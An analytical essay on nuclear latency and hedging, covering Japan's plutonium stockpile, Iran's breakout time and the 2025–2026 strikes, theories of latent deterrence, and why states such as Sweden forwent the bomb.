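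The index is still useful because it gives an idea of which states have the industrial base to start a programme from nothing and eventually finish it. A count of enrichment and reprocessing plants gives an idea of which states could build a bomb soon, but it doesn't distinguish between states that have no plants. Finland and Jamaica both have none, although Finland runs several power reactors and would get to a bomb sooner.

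The two measures also treat closed plants differently. The main version of Jo and Gartzke's index assumes that a country keeps any ability it has gained, even if the factories close. When Fuhrmann and Tkach test the effects of latency, they count a state as latent only while it has a plant in operation. South Africa fits neither rule well. It closed its enrichment plants in the 1990s, but it still owns highly enriched uranium from the bombs it dismantled. Its engineers kept some of their knowledge after the plants closed, but most of them must have retired by now.

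Neither measure is much evidence of whether a state could make a working device. That step is easier than getting the fissile material, but it can still go wrong. North Korea had plutonium for well over a decade before its first test in 2006, and the explosion was much weaker than the government had told China to expect.

### By-product or hedge

A state can become latent without anyone in its government wanting a bomb. The Dutch enrichment plant belongs to Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners that sells enriched uranium for power stations. More governments may soon want their own plants to fuel power stations. The United States has banned imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, and RSIS notes that some countries are considering enriching uranium themselves in case fuel runs short.

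Other states keep or build latency on purpose so they can build a bomb if they later choose to, which is called hedging. Hedging doesn't require a secret order to build a weapon, and it doesn't necessarily breach the NPT.

Hedging is hard to prove because the same plant can serve both civil and military purposes. Hedging is more likely when a state makes much more fissile material than its reactors need, hides sites from inspectors, or gives its armed forces a large role in a supposedly civil programme. Work on long-range missiles is another sign, and so is a serious dispute with a neighbour. Many states show one or two of these signs for innocent reasons.

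Iran showed nearly all of them. Its one working nuclear power station runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), yet Iran was enriching its own uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA said at the time it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Hedging would explain both facts, since Iran may have wanted to be near a bomb without having decided to build one.

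People in the same government can also have different aims. Engineers may want to recycle fuel while a few diplomats or generals quietly value the option of a bomb. The best evidence of hedging is therefore what officials wrote or said, and there is quite a lot of it for Japan.

### How close is Japan?

Japan has very little fuel of its own and decided early on to get as much energy as it could from imported uranium. Its main fuel plants are at Rokkasho, a village in the north, where an enrichment plant has made reactor fuel since 1992. A large reprocessing plant has been under construction next to it since 1993. Its completion has been delayed repeatedly, and it is unclear how the recycling policy behind it will proceed, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). A smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai opened in 1977 and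 has since closed.

Most of Japan's plutonium came from Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese spent fuel under contract. Japan meant to burn the plutonium in its reactors, but few reactors have ever used it, so the stock built up. It is now about 44 tonnes, according to WION's *China Sounds Nuclear Alarm Over Japan’s 44-Tonne Plutonium Stockpile* (2026). The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, is 8 kg. At 8 kg each, 44 tonnes would be enough for about 5,500 weapons.

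Most of that plutonium is still in Britain and France, which makes the total less alarming than it sounds. Japan declared that only about 8.6 tonnes were on its own soil at the end of 2024, but that is still more than a thousand significant quantities. A shortage of material would therefore not stop Japan from building a bomb.

Japan is probably much further from a bomb than journalists imply when they describe it as "a screwdriver's turn away." Fuhrmann calls that description a bit of an exaggeration. There is no public evidence that Japan has designed a warhead or built and tested the parts of one. IAEA inspectors also watch the plutonium in Japan, so the government could hardly take any for a weapon without the world finding out. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei Shimbun published the findings of an internal government study, which estimated that Japan would need three to five years to build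 a prototype warhead. A determined government might do it faster in an emergency, but it would still need much longer than the phrase implies.

The political obstacles are at least as large. Since 1967 every Japanese government has upheld the "three non-nuclear principles", a pledge not to produce, possess or host nuclear weapons. Japan's basic law on atomic energy allows only peaceful uses. To build a bomb, Japan would also have to leave the NPT or violate it.

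Even so, some officials have wanted to keep the option. A secret Foreign Ministry planning paper of 1969 recommended that Japan not acquire nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them, which is almost exactly what hedging means. Fuhrmann also quotes two former defence ministers. One said that Japan's latency has "very great defensive deterrent functions", and the other, Shigeru Ishiba, who later became prime minister, called it a "tacit nuclear deterrent". Neither was speaking for the government at the time. Their remarks suggest that at least part of the Japanese elite sees the fuel plants as more than an energy policy, though they don't show that latency deters anyone.

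The debate has recently become more open. In December 2025 an official who advises Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security caused an uproar by saying that Japan should have nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that Japan could not avoid discussing them (Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). The government is considering whether to revise the three principles. Takaichi has mainly criticised the ban on hosting, which concerns American weapons rather than Japanese ones.

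Japanese voters seem less keen on a change. Johnson cites an April 2026 poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun in which 75 percent wanted to keep the principles and 21 percent wanted to revise them. A Japanese bomb therefore still looks unlikely, though a serving minister can now raise the idea in public.

### Breakout time

Governments that worry about a particular state usually want an estimate of its breakout time, the weeks or months it would need to make enough fissile material for one weapon once it decided to. Breakout time depends mainly on how much enriched uranium the state already has, how far it has enriched that uranium, and how many centrifuges it can run.

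Breakout time was central to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. American officials said Iran was then two or three months from having enough material for one bomb, and they designed the limits in the deal to extend this to at least a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. By 2023 the American estimate was under two weeks.

The last detailed figures for Iran's enriched uranium date from just before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency worked out the rest from past operating records.

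For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is 60 percent uranium-235 by weight, so about 42 kg of it contains that much (25 ÷ 0.6). Both the verified 432.9 kg and the full estimate of 440.9 kg are between ten and eleven times that amount, which is why news reports say Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

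Ten is a rough number, and a skilled weapons programme might get more bombs out of the same stock. A significant quantity is a planning figure for inspections, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*. It allows for some losses in manufacturing, though people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses a figure half as large as the IAEA's. If the IAEA also halved its figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for that. The IAEA's figure therefore partly reflects what governments are willing to spend.

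More importantly, ten is an amount, so an analyst who wants a time also has to estimate how fast Iran's centrifuges could finish the enrichment. They could have finished quickly, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time uranium is enriched to 60 percent. *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025), from JINSA, a Washington think tank that campaigns for a tough policy on Iran, estimates that Iran could have brought the whole stock to 90 percent in less than a month.

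Even then Iran would have had only the weapons-grade uranium, and would still have had to turn it into metal parts and build the rest of the weapon. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress that Iran could make the material for a bomb in under two weeks but would need several more months to make the weapon.

The IAEA publishes estimates of how long one of these later steps takes, the conversion of nuclear material into finished metal parts. The estimates are one to three weeks if the state starts with a compound of highly enriched uranium, and three to twelve months if it starts with low-enriched uranium. The IAEA uses these deliberately cautious estimates to decide how often to inspect. It assumes that the state has all the factories it needs and has already built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The estimates exclude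 final assembly and everything after it.

A short breakout time is still a good reason to worry. Fissile material is the part of a programme that inspectors track best, and once a state has moved it to a secret workshop, the remaining steps are much harder to see or stop. Breakout time is roughly how much warning outsiders would get if the state used its known plants and they noticed at once. If the state used a secret enrichment plant, they might get no warning.

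Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence. The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy. But the IAEA has not had access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has left. In November 2026 the agency still could not verify what had happened to Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, the Associated Press reported.

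## Does stopping short of a bomb make a state safer?

A short breakout time could protect a state or endanger it. Its enemies may leave it alone for fear of driving it to build a bomb, or they may attack before it can. Some governments have gambled that their enemies would hold back. Political scientists call this strategy latent deterrence. A state uses its ability to build a bomb, without having one, to discourage attack or gain influence.

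In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, gave an unusually blunt warning that if anyone attacked Yugoslavia, it would arm itself with nuclear weapons and a third world war would follow. He added that whether it started making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had research reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade, but no weapon. Nobody invaded, but this is weak evidence that the warning worked, since it is unclear whether anyone was planning to.

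Fuhrmann opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) with the example of Kukoč's warning. The chapter, from his book *Influence Without Arms*, sets out his theory of when such threats succeed.

### How a state can deter without a weapon

A threat deters an attacker only if the state making it can carry it out and might really do so. The attacker must also believe that it will be spared if it holds back. A state that already has nuclear weapons can easily convince others of this, because hardly anyone expects a surprise nuclear strike in peacetime. A state that threatens to build a bomb has a much harder time, because its enemies may suspect that it will build one whatever they do.

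Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways latency might deter. In one, "deterrence by proliferation", a state threatens to build a bomb but not necessarily to use it. Building the bomb can still be a serious punishment, because it limits what the state's rivals can do militarily and embarrasses the leader who provoked it. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, tried this in 1961, when he said Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. The threat didn't stop Israel from building them, and Egypt never carried it out.

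"Deterrence by delayed attack" is the threat to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. A state need not make the threat openly if its enemies can infer it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, whose rivals have to consider that a long war might end with a Japanese nuclear strike. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year. The Japanese government's 2006 study estimated three to five years, but for a prototype warhead.

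"Deterrence by doubt" relies on the attacker's fear that the state may already have a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, wondered whether Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops. Iraq had none, but Saddam Hussein had ordered a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped for a first weapon by April 1991. The ground war went ahead in February despite the generals' worry.

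### Why it often fails

Delay weakens all these threats. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to worry about a bomb that does not exist yet, or may expect to win the war or destroy the nuclear plants before it is built. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and a bomb that takes a year to build would not be ready in time to stop an invasion that fast. Even a leader who expects the bomb to be built may not care much, because someone else may be in office by then.

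Carrying out the threat would also hurt the state that made it, because a nuclear arsenal is expensive and likely to bring sanctions and quarrels with allies. A rival may therefore think the threat is a bluff, especially in a minor dispute.

A nuclear programme may also provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an enemy's nuclear plants to stop it from getting a bomb.

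Fuhrmann argues that a state can reduce these problems if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about, the stakes are high, and it shows restraint.

A state that already has an enrichment or reprocessing plant can build a bomb sooner. Countries have taken about ten years on average to go from starting work on enrichment or reprocessing to making fissile material in significant quantities, and a state with a plant can skip most of that. A plant also draws other governments' attention. In the early 1980s Belgium could probably have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but other governments worried only about Argentina, which was actively working on enrichment while Belgium was not.

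A threat to build a bomb is believable when the stakes are high. Nobody would have expected Japan to build one when Russian military aircraft briefly entered its airspace in January 2006, but they might if Japan were invaded.

Restraint means convincing others that the state has no bomb and won't build one if they leave it alone. The state can do this by keeping to the NPT and avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as preparing a test site. Restraint lowers the risk of a preventive attack, and deterrence by proliferation can't work without it. But it undermines deterrence by doubt, which requires others to be unsure whether the state has a bomb.

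Even for states that meet all three conditions, Fuhrmann expects the benefits to be "small and inconsistently obtained". In August 2026, after the attacks on Iran, *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) still named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed to benefit. All three are American allies, so if nobody attacks them, it will be hard to tell whether their enrichment plants are part of the reason.

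### What happened between rivals

Fuhrmann tested the theory on pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010, looking at how their relations changed after one of them acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He measured relations by how similarly the two states voted at the United Nations.

Relations between states change for many reasons besides latency, so just comparing votes before and after would be misleading. He therefore used matching and weighting to build a comparison group of similar pairs of states, and difference-in-differences to compare the changes in the two groups. For example, if voting similarity rose by 15 percent in pairs with a newly latent state and by 5 percent in the comparison pairs, the estimated effect of latency would be 10 percentage points.

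He found that the effect depended on what the latent state seemed to want. When it showed restraint, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar, and this lasted for at least six years. When it was racing for a bomb, their positions became 10 to 32 percent less similar.

The method removes influences that affect all pairs equally, such as a change in what the UN debates, but it can't remove every other influence. A government that is already mending relations with its rival may also be more inclined to keep its nuclear programme modest, so restraint and friendlier votes could have a common cause. The method also depends on judging which states were racing, and intentions are hard to establish even decades later.

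UN votes are useful because nearly all governments vote on the same resolutions, year after year. A lasting change in how two rivals vote probably reflects a change in their foreign policies. But most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a state gives up little by voting with a rival, and two states that vote alike can still fight. The measure also doesn't show whether the rival became more accommodating or the latent state came round to the rival's views.

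Fuhrmann's *Reaping Rewards* (2024), the statistical chapter of his book, also tests outcomes closer to safety, including deadly military disputes, international crises and the stationing of American troops. In a talk on the book, he reported that latent states that showed restraint had fewer crises, and that those allied to the United States eventually got more American troops. States racing for a bomb got much less reliable protection and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. These results fit the theory, though they rest on a small number of countries.

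Other scholars are more sceptical. The political scientists Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, whom Fuhrmann quotes, concluded from their own analysis that "latency by itself provides few security benefits". The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that in a crisis latent states would rush to arm before their rivals did.

Waltz and several other sceptics were mainly responding to the writer Jonathan Schell, who suggested in 1984 that the nuclear powers could dismantle their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them, and that this would deter war just as well. The sceptics may be right that it would not. But latency could still be better than nothing for a state that has no bomb while others do.

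Tristan Volpe's objection applies more directly to today's latent states. Volpe, a political scientist who studies how states use latency to extract concessions, thinks a state needs enough nuclear technology to make its threats believable, but not so much that others stop believing its promises. Brewer (2026) points out in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* that Iran was well past that point.

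### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT and the reactor had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that without the strike Israel would have had to sit by while Saddam Hussein made three, four or five bombs.

Historians still argue over whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. Iraq lost the reactor, but in the following years Saddam put far more money and people into the secret programme that inspectors missed until 1991. He had already been interested in a bomb, so it is hard to know what he would have done without the raid.

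On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. American officials later said it was a reactor built with North Korean help, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was a reactor. Syria denied this. It did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to rebuild.

In both cases Israel could do most of the damage by hitting one site, and the reactor was not yet running, so there was little risk of spreading radioactive material. According to Fuhrmann, Israeli officials were confident that al-Kibar was all Syria had. Neither country had the sort of plant his theory requires, so the raids do not contradict it. But they suggest that a state may be in most danger on the way to latency, when its programme is advanced enough to alarm an enemy but still small enough to destroy.

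Fuhrmann reasoned that a state with working enrichment plants would be a much less attractive target, though it could still be attacked. Its facilities would be scattered, its engineers could rebuild them, and an attacker could never be sure of having found them all. He also mentioned Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which is about 300 feet under a mountain.

### Iran on the threshold

Iran stopped its secret weapons programme in 2003 and spent the next two decades hedging, mainly by improving its ability to enrich uranium. Three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran began enriching to 20 and then 60 percent. War on the Rocks suggests it may have hoped to pressure Washington into returning to the deal.

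In October 2023 Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supported, attacked Israel, and Israel invaded Gaza. Other armed groups backed by Iran joined in, and Iran was soon in conflict with two stronger, nuclear-armed opponents. To keep the fighting away from its own territory, Iran relied on these groups, its missiles and its ability to build a bomb.

At first this seemed to work. Brewer reports that the United States discouraged its European allies from censuring Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared Iran would expand its nuclear programme in response. The United States was also slow to hit back hard at the militias, which had attacked American forces more than 170 times by early February 2024. It is unclear how much of this restraint was due to latency, since the American government badly wanted to avoid a regional war anyway.

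Iranian officials seem to have credited latency with much of the country's deterrence. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, was asked on television whether it was time to make nuclear weapons. He replied that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

In April 2024 Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for the Israeli response, its officials began to say openly that it might build a bomb. Most prominently, the officer responsible for protecting the nuclear sites said that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. This was deterrence by proliferation, much like Kukoč's warning in 1977, except that Iran was far closer to a bomb.

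Israel responded on a small scale, destroying some air defence equipment that protected a nuclear site. Iranian leaders may have concluded that their threats had worked, but they soon had reason to doubt it. That autumn Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. In October Israel bombed Iran's missile factories and its best air defences. It left the main nuclear sites alone, but Brewer doubts that it did so for fear of an Iranian bomb.

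Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats as the danger grew. Brewer takes this as a sign that they had come to see the programme as a target. The officials also made diplomatic overtures, while scientists secretly did computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives research useful for a weapon. By early 2025 Iran was reportedly looking into quicker ways to make a crude device.

American intelligence did not regard this research as a decision to build a bomb. In March 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, repeated the assessment that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a weapon, according to *The Iran Israel War* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Mitzpeh. Brewer nevertheless considers the research a key factor in Israel's decision to attack.

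### What the attacks destroyed, and what inspectors lost

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, scientists and military leaders. The United States joined in and bombed the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and the tunnels at Isfahan. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but not the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Brewer says was in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

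The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in the same month as talks on its nuclear programme. This war was much broader than the last, and the opening strikes killed Khamenei. A ceasefire held from April until fighting resumed in July. The attackers again hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but they clearly had wider aims. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that air power can delay a programme the size of Iran's but can't eliminate it without ground troops.

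The attacks also left the IAEA without most of its knowledge of the programme. Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and they lost most of their remaining access when the second war began. In September 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had been given virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months, Israel National News reported.

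The agency is particularly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked that day. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency told governments that it did not know exactly where the plant was, what condition it was in or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe that the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, which were among the targets in 2025. It could be wrecked or empty, or Iran could be able to enrich uranium there unobserved.

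Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same tunnels. But the IAEA can't establish how much there is now, what form it is in or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

In June 2026 Grossi said inspections of the sites were "going to happen", according to Euronews. They had not happened by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

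Nothing appeared to have changed in early December. Eslami, who had told television viewers in 2024 that Iran had achieved deterrence, now said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks. He added that Iran would rebuild the damaged installations with its own expertise, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV.

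The strikes therefore set back the programme that outsiders could see and made what remained much harder to monitor. Israel and the United States could reasonably prefer this to an Iran with three working enrichment plants. But if Iran now decided to build a bomb in secret, inspectors would be less likely to notice than in early June 2025.

### Too close to a bomb, or not close enough?

Many commentators think latency itself brought on the attacks. An article in Asia Times warns that Japan and South Korea may likewise be close enough to a bomb to alarm their adversaries but not close enough to deter them. Brewer finds that as Iran's nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025, its security declined.

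Latency can't be the whole explanation, because Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent for four years before Israel attacked the plants. Iran's nuclear programme had already given Israel a reason to attack, but in 2024 Iran lost much of its ability to defend itself and hit back, which gave Israel the opportunity. The weapons research probably added some urgency.

Other commentators draw the opposite lesson, that Iran's mistake was to stop short of a bomb. A commentary in National Security Journal argues that threshold status "deterred nothing" and hints that only a finished weapon would have been a deterrent. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody has attacked it since. *Unraveling the Regime?*, published by The Soufan Center in August 2025, judged that the American strikes had probably given Iran a stronger incentive to finish a weapon.

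The Diplomatic Insight's *The Iran War Has Broken Nuclear Deterrence Theory* adds that Iran accepted unusually strict inspections under the 2015 deal and ended up at war anyway. That is a fair complaint against the United States, which left the deal while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. It is weaker evidence that restraint is useless, because Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until years after Iran had abandoned the deal's limits.

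A nuclear bomb would not have protected Iran from every attack. Iran itself fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, which has nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes how Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in June 2025 and attacked its air bases. But neither attack was an attempt to disarm a nuclear power or kill its leader, and a few Iranian bombs might well have prevented an attack on the scale of February 2026.

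But Iran would first have had to build a bomb, and Israeli intelligence was good enough to plant an explosive in a guest's bedroom in Iran, which killed the political leader of Hamas in July 2024. If Israel had noticed Iran rushing to build a nuclear weapon, it would probably have attacked sooner. North Korea was better protected while it was building its bomb. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery.

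The two lessons are compatible, because being close to a bomb may be more dangerous than either having one or being far from one. If so, a state that is not yet close would be safer staying where it is, even if its leaders envied North Korea.

It is harder to tell whether Iran counts against Fuhrmann's theory. Brewer says Iran arguably met all three conditions and should have succeeded. It certainly had the plants, and the stakes were high, but its restraint is doubtful. It was still in the NPT and, as far as American intelligence could tell, had not decided to build a weapon. But it had enriched far more uranium to 60 percent than it had any civilian use for, threatened to build a bomb, and resumed research relevant to one.

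If that counts as a lack of restraint, the case doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts that an unrestrained state risks a preventive attack. But restraint works only if the rival believes in it, and outsiders may not learn what the rival believed until it attacks. Israel might not have trusted any Iranian programme that included enrichment, however carefully Iran behaved.

None of the countries Fuhrmann considers well placed has an enemy both as suspicious and as able to attack as Israel. For them, latency is probably fairly safe and perhaps mildly useful. A state with such an enemy would take a serious risk by relying on latency, particularly if its other defences were weak.

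## Did governments give up the bomb for reasons of their own?

Most states that set out towards a bomb gave up long before anyone considered attacking them. Sweden, Argentina, Brazil and Australia all turned away from nuclear weapons without being bombed, and South Africa dismantled weapons it had already built.

Explanations of proliferation are often divided into supply-side ones, which focus on what states are able to get, such as technology and fissile material, and demand-side ones, which focus on what states want. Robichaud takes a demand-side view in Asterisk, arguing that there are only nine nuclear states because nearly all the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against it.

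That doesn't settle whether they decided freely. A government may stop wanting a bomb because its voters hate the idea, or because a stronger state has made the consequences of pursuing one too severe.

### Why a government might not want a bomb

American officials and scholars long held that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they can't meet in any other way. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, called this the security model. It implies that a state will give up its programme when the threat shrinks or an ally offers credible protection. If a state gave up its programme while its enemies were getting stronger and its allies less reliable, that would be evidence against the model. Sagan complained that scholars rarely tested it this way, and instead worked backwards from a decision about the bomb to the threat that "must" have caused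 it.

Sagan's domestic politics model focuses on the people inside a state who would gain from a bomb, such as nuclear scientists who want bigger budgets, officers who want new weapons and politicians who want votes. In this model, programmes thrive when these people control the decision and end when they lose power, even if foreign threats stay the same.

India is Sagan's best case. After China's test in 1964, India didn't rush to build a bomb or consistently seek an ally's protection. Its officials and scientists argued for years about what to do. Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test with a small circle of advisers, and the defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision only ten days before the explosion. Her government was very unpopular before the test, and an Indian polling institute found that her support rose by a third in the month after it. Sagan admits that this doesn't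 prove her motive, since she never explained the decision to the scientists.

In the norms model, states build the bomb as a symbol, much as a poor country might run a national airline because its leaders think a modern state should have one. The bomb's symbolism can change. Sagan thinks France built it largely to remain a great power, while Italy, Sweden and several other European countries that faced a similar Soviet threat did not build one. By the 1990s, a new nuclear state would have been associated with Iraq and North Korea.

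Ukraine made its choice in that later climate. Support among Ukrainians for keeping nuclear weapons rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993, yet parliament voted overwhelmingly in November 1994 to join the NPT. Western governments had also threatened economic consequences. Sagan argues that the treaty made those threats more credible and helped Ukraine accept payment for disarming. The norms model would be wrong if governments had argued about the bomb in the same way before and after the treaty.

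Sagan regretted that nobody had worked out when the bomb's domestic supporters win. The political scientist Etel Solingen proposed an answer in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) and developed it in the book *Nuclear Logics* (2007). She argues that leaders who stay in power by delivering exports and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it deters investors and invites sanctions, while leaders who rely on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalist feeling have less to lose. Her theory therefore predicts that restraint will go with economic opening. India fits this poorly, because it began opening its economy in 1991 and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

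Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* that the few leaders who definitely wanted a bomb were "oppositional nationalists", who combined fear of a hated enemy with great pride in what their own nation could do. Leaders who have the fear without the pride look for a strong ally, while those with only the pride may build an advanced civil nuclear industry and lecture other countries about disarmament. Hymans counts India's prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee among the oppositional nationalists. An article from Smith College quotes Vajpayee as saying, within weeks of taking office in 1998, that "there was no need for much thought" about testing. If Hymans is right, nuclear policy should change when the leader changes, even if the threat doesn't.

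Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) uses social psychology to explain how a norm could affect a government. Some officials are persuaded that a bomb is wrong or useless. Others still see its attractions but don't want their country to be an outcast, or they copy a country they admire. If her account is right, officials will worry about their country's standing even in private, and more so as the treaty gains members. Secret papers that discussed only money and military targets would be evidence against it.

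### Sweden

Sweden was neutral, had no formal ally and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. Its defence research institute began studying atomic weapons soon after Hiroshima. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for a Swedish bomb. Swedish officers mainly wanted tactical weapons, which are small enough to use on a battlefield, so that they could destroy an invasion fleet or the ports it sailed from.

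The governing Social Democrats had to decide, and they were split. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards building a bomb, while his foreign minister, Östen Undén, and the party's women's federation opposed it. From 1958 the government put off the choice and funded "protection research", which was officially about defending Sweden against nuclear attack but also taught the scientists a good deal about building a weapon.

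Postponing the decision favoured the opponents. In the late 1950s more Swedes supported a bomb than opposed it, but by the late 1960s a large majority were against it. Many officers also became less keen once they saw that a bomb would compete for money with aircraft and other conventional forces. Meanwhile, Swedish diplomats were campaigning for disarmament in Geneva. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, and the government ended the remaining work over the next few years.

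The United States had some influence. It sold Sweden reactor technology and enriched fuel on condition that they be used only for peaceful purposes. They were cheap enough to undermine Sweden's plan for reactors that would run on its own uranium and could also have produced plutonium for weapons. An American policy paper of 1960 ruled out helping Sweden get nuclear weapons but foresaw coming to its aid if the Soviet Union attacked. Swedish officers had quiet contacts with NATO and some reason to expect that help.

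The historian Thomas Jonter, who reconstructed the programme from Swedish archives, doesn't attribute the outcome to any one of these causes. American policy made a bomb more expensive and perhaps less necessary, but there is little sign that Washington forced the decision. Sweden is a poor test of the theories because almost all of them fit. It had a divided ruling party, an economy that depended on exports, growing public disapproval of the bomb and some hope of American protection.

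### How the taboo on use lowers the bomb's value

Swedlund's generation often thought of small nuclear weapons as more powerful artillery. That became harder to believe as details spread of what the bombs had done to people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and as one war after another ended without anyone using a nuclear weapon. Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist best known for studying this change, calls the result a nuclear taboo and argues that it helped keep American leaders from using the bomb in Korea and Vietnam when they considered it.

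Robichaud connects the taboo on using the bomb to the norm against acquiring one. If a government expects the taboo to keep it from using nuclear weapons in an ordinary war, the weapons are less useful to it and its threats to use them are less believable. It would still have to pay for them and face other countries' disapproval. A bomb might still deter an enemy that threatened the country's existence, since the enemy couldn't count on restraint then. The taboo therefore reduces the bomb's value more for states like Sweden, which wanted battlefield weapons, than for states like Israel, which feared for their survival.

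The taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than its proponents hope. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill 100,000 civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve. They were answering a hypothetical question, and a president might be more cautious. But the result suggests that many people's revulsion at using the bomb depends on what their country would lose by not using it.

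The nuclear powers also undercut the taboo. The United States protects its allies partly by reserving the right to use nuclear weapons first. Sagan points out that this policy may reassure an ally that would otherwise build a bomb, but may also suggest to other countries that great powers make nuclear threats.

### Argentina and Brazil

Brazil and Argentina had been rivals since the nineteenth century, though they had not fought a war since 1828. In the 1970s both had military governments, and neither would accept the NPT. American records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that Brazil saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty. Brazil also wanted to keep the right to make "peaceful" nuclear explosives, and Argentina would not sign unless Brazil did.

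By the end of the decade both countries were secretly working on enrichment. Many outsiders assumed they were racing for a bomb, but Hymans argues that Argentina never wanted one. Even if he is right, each country could have come to fear the other's programme enough to start a real race.

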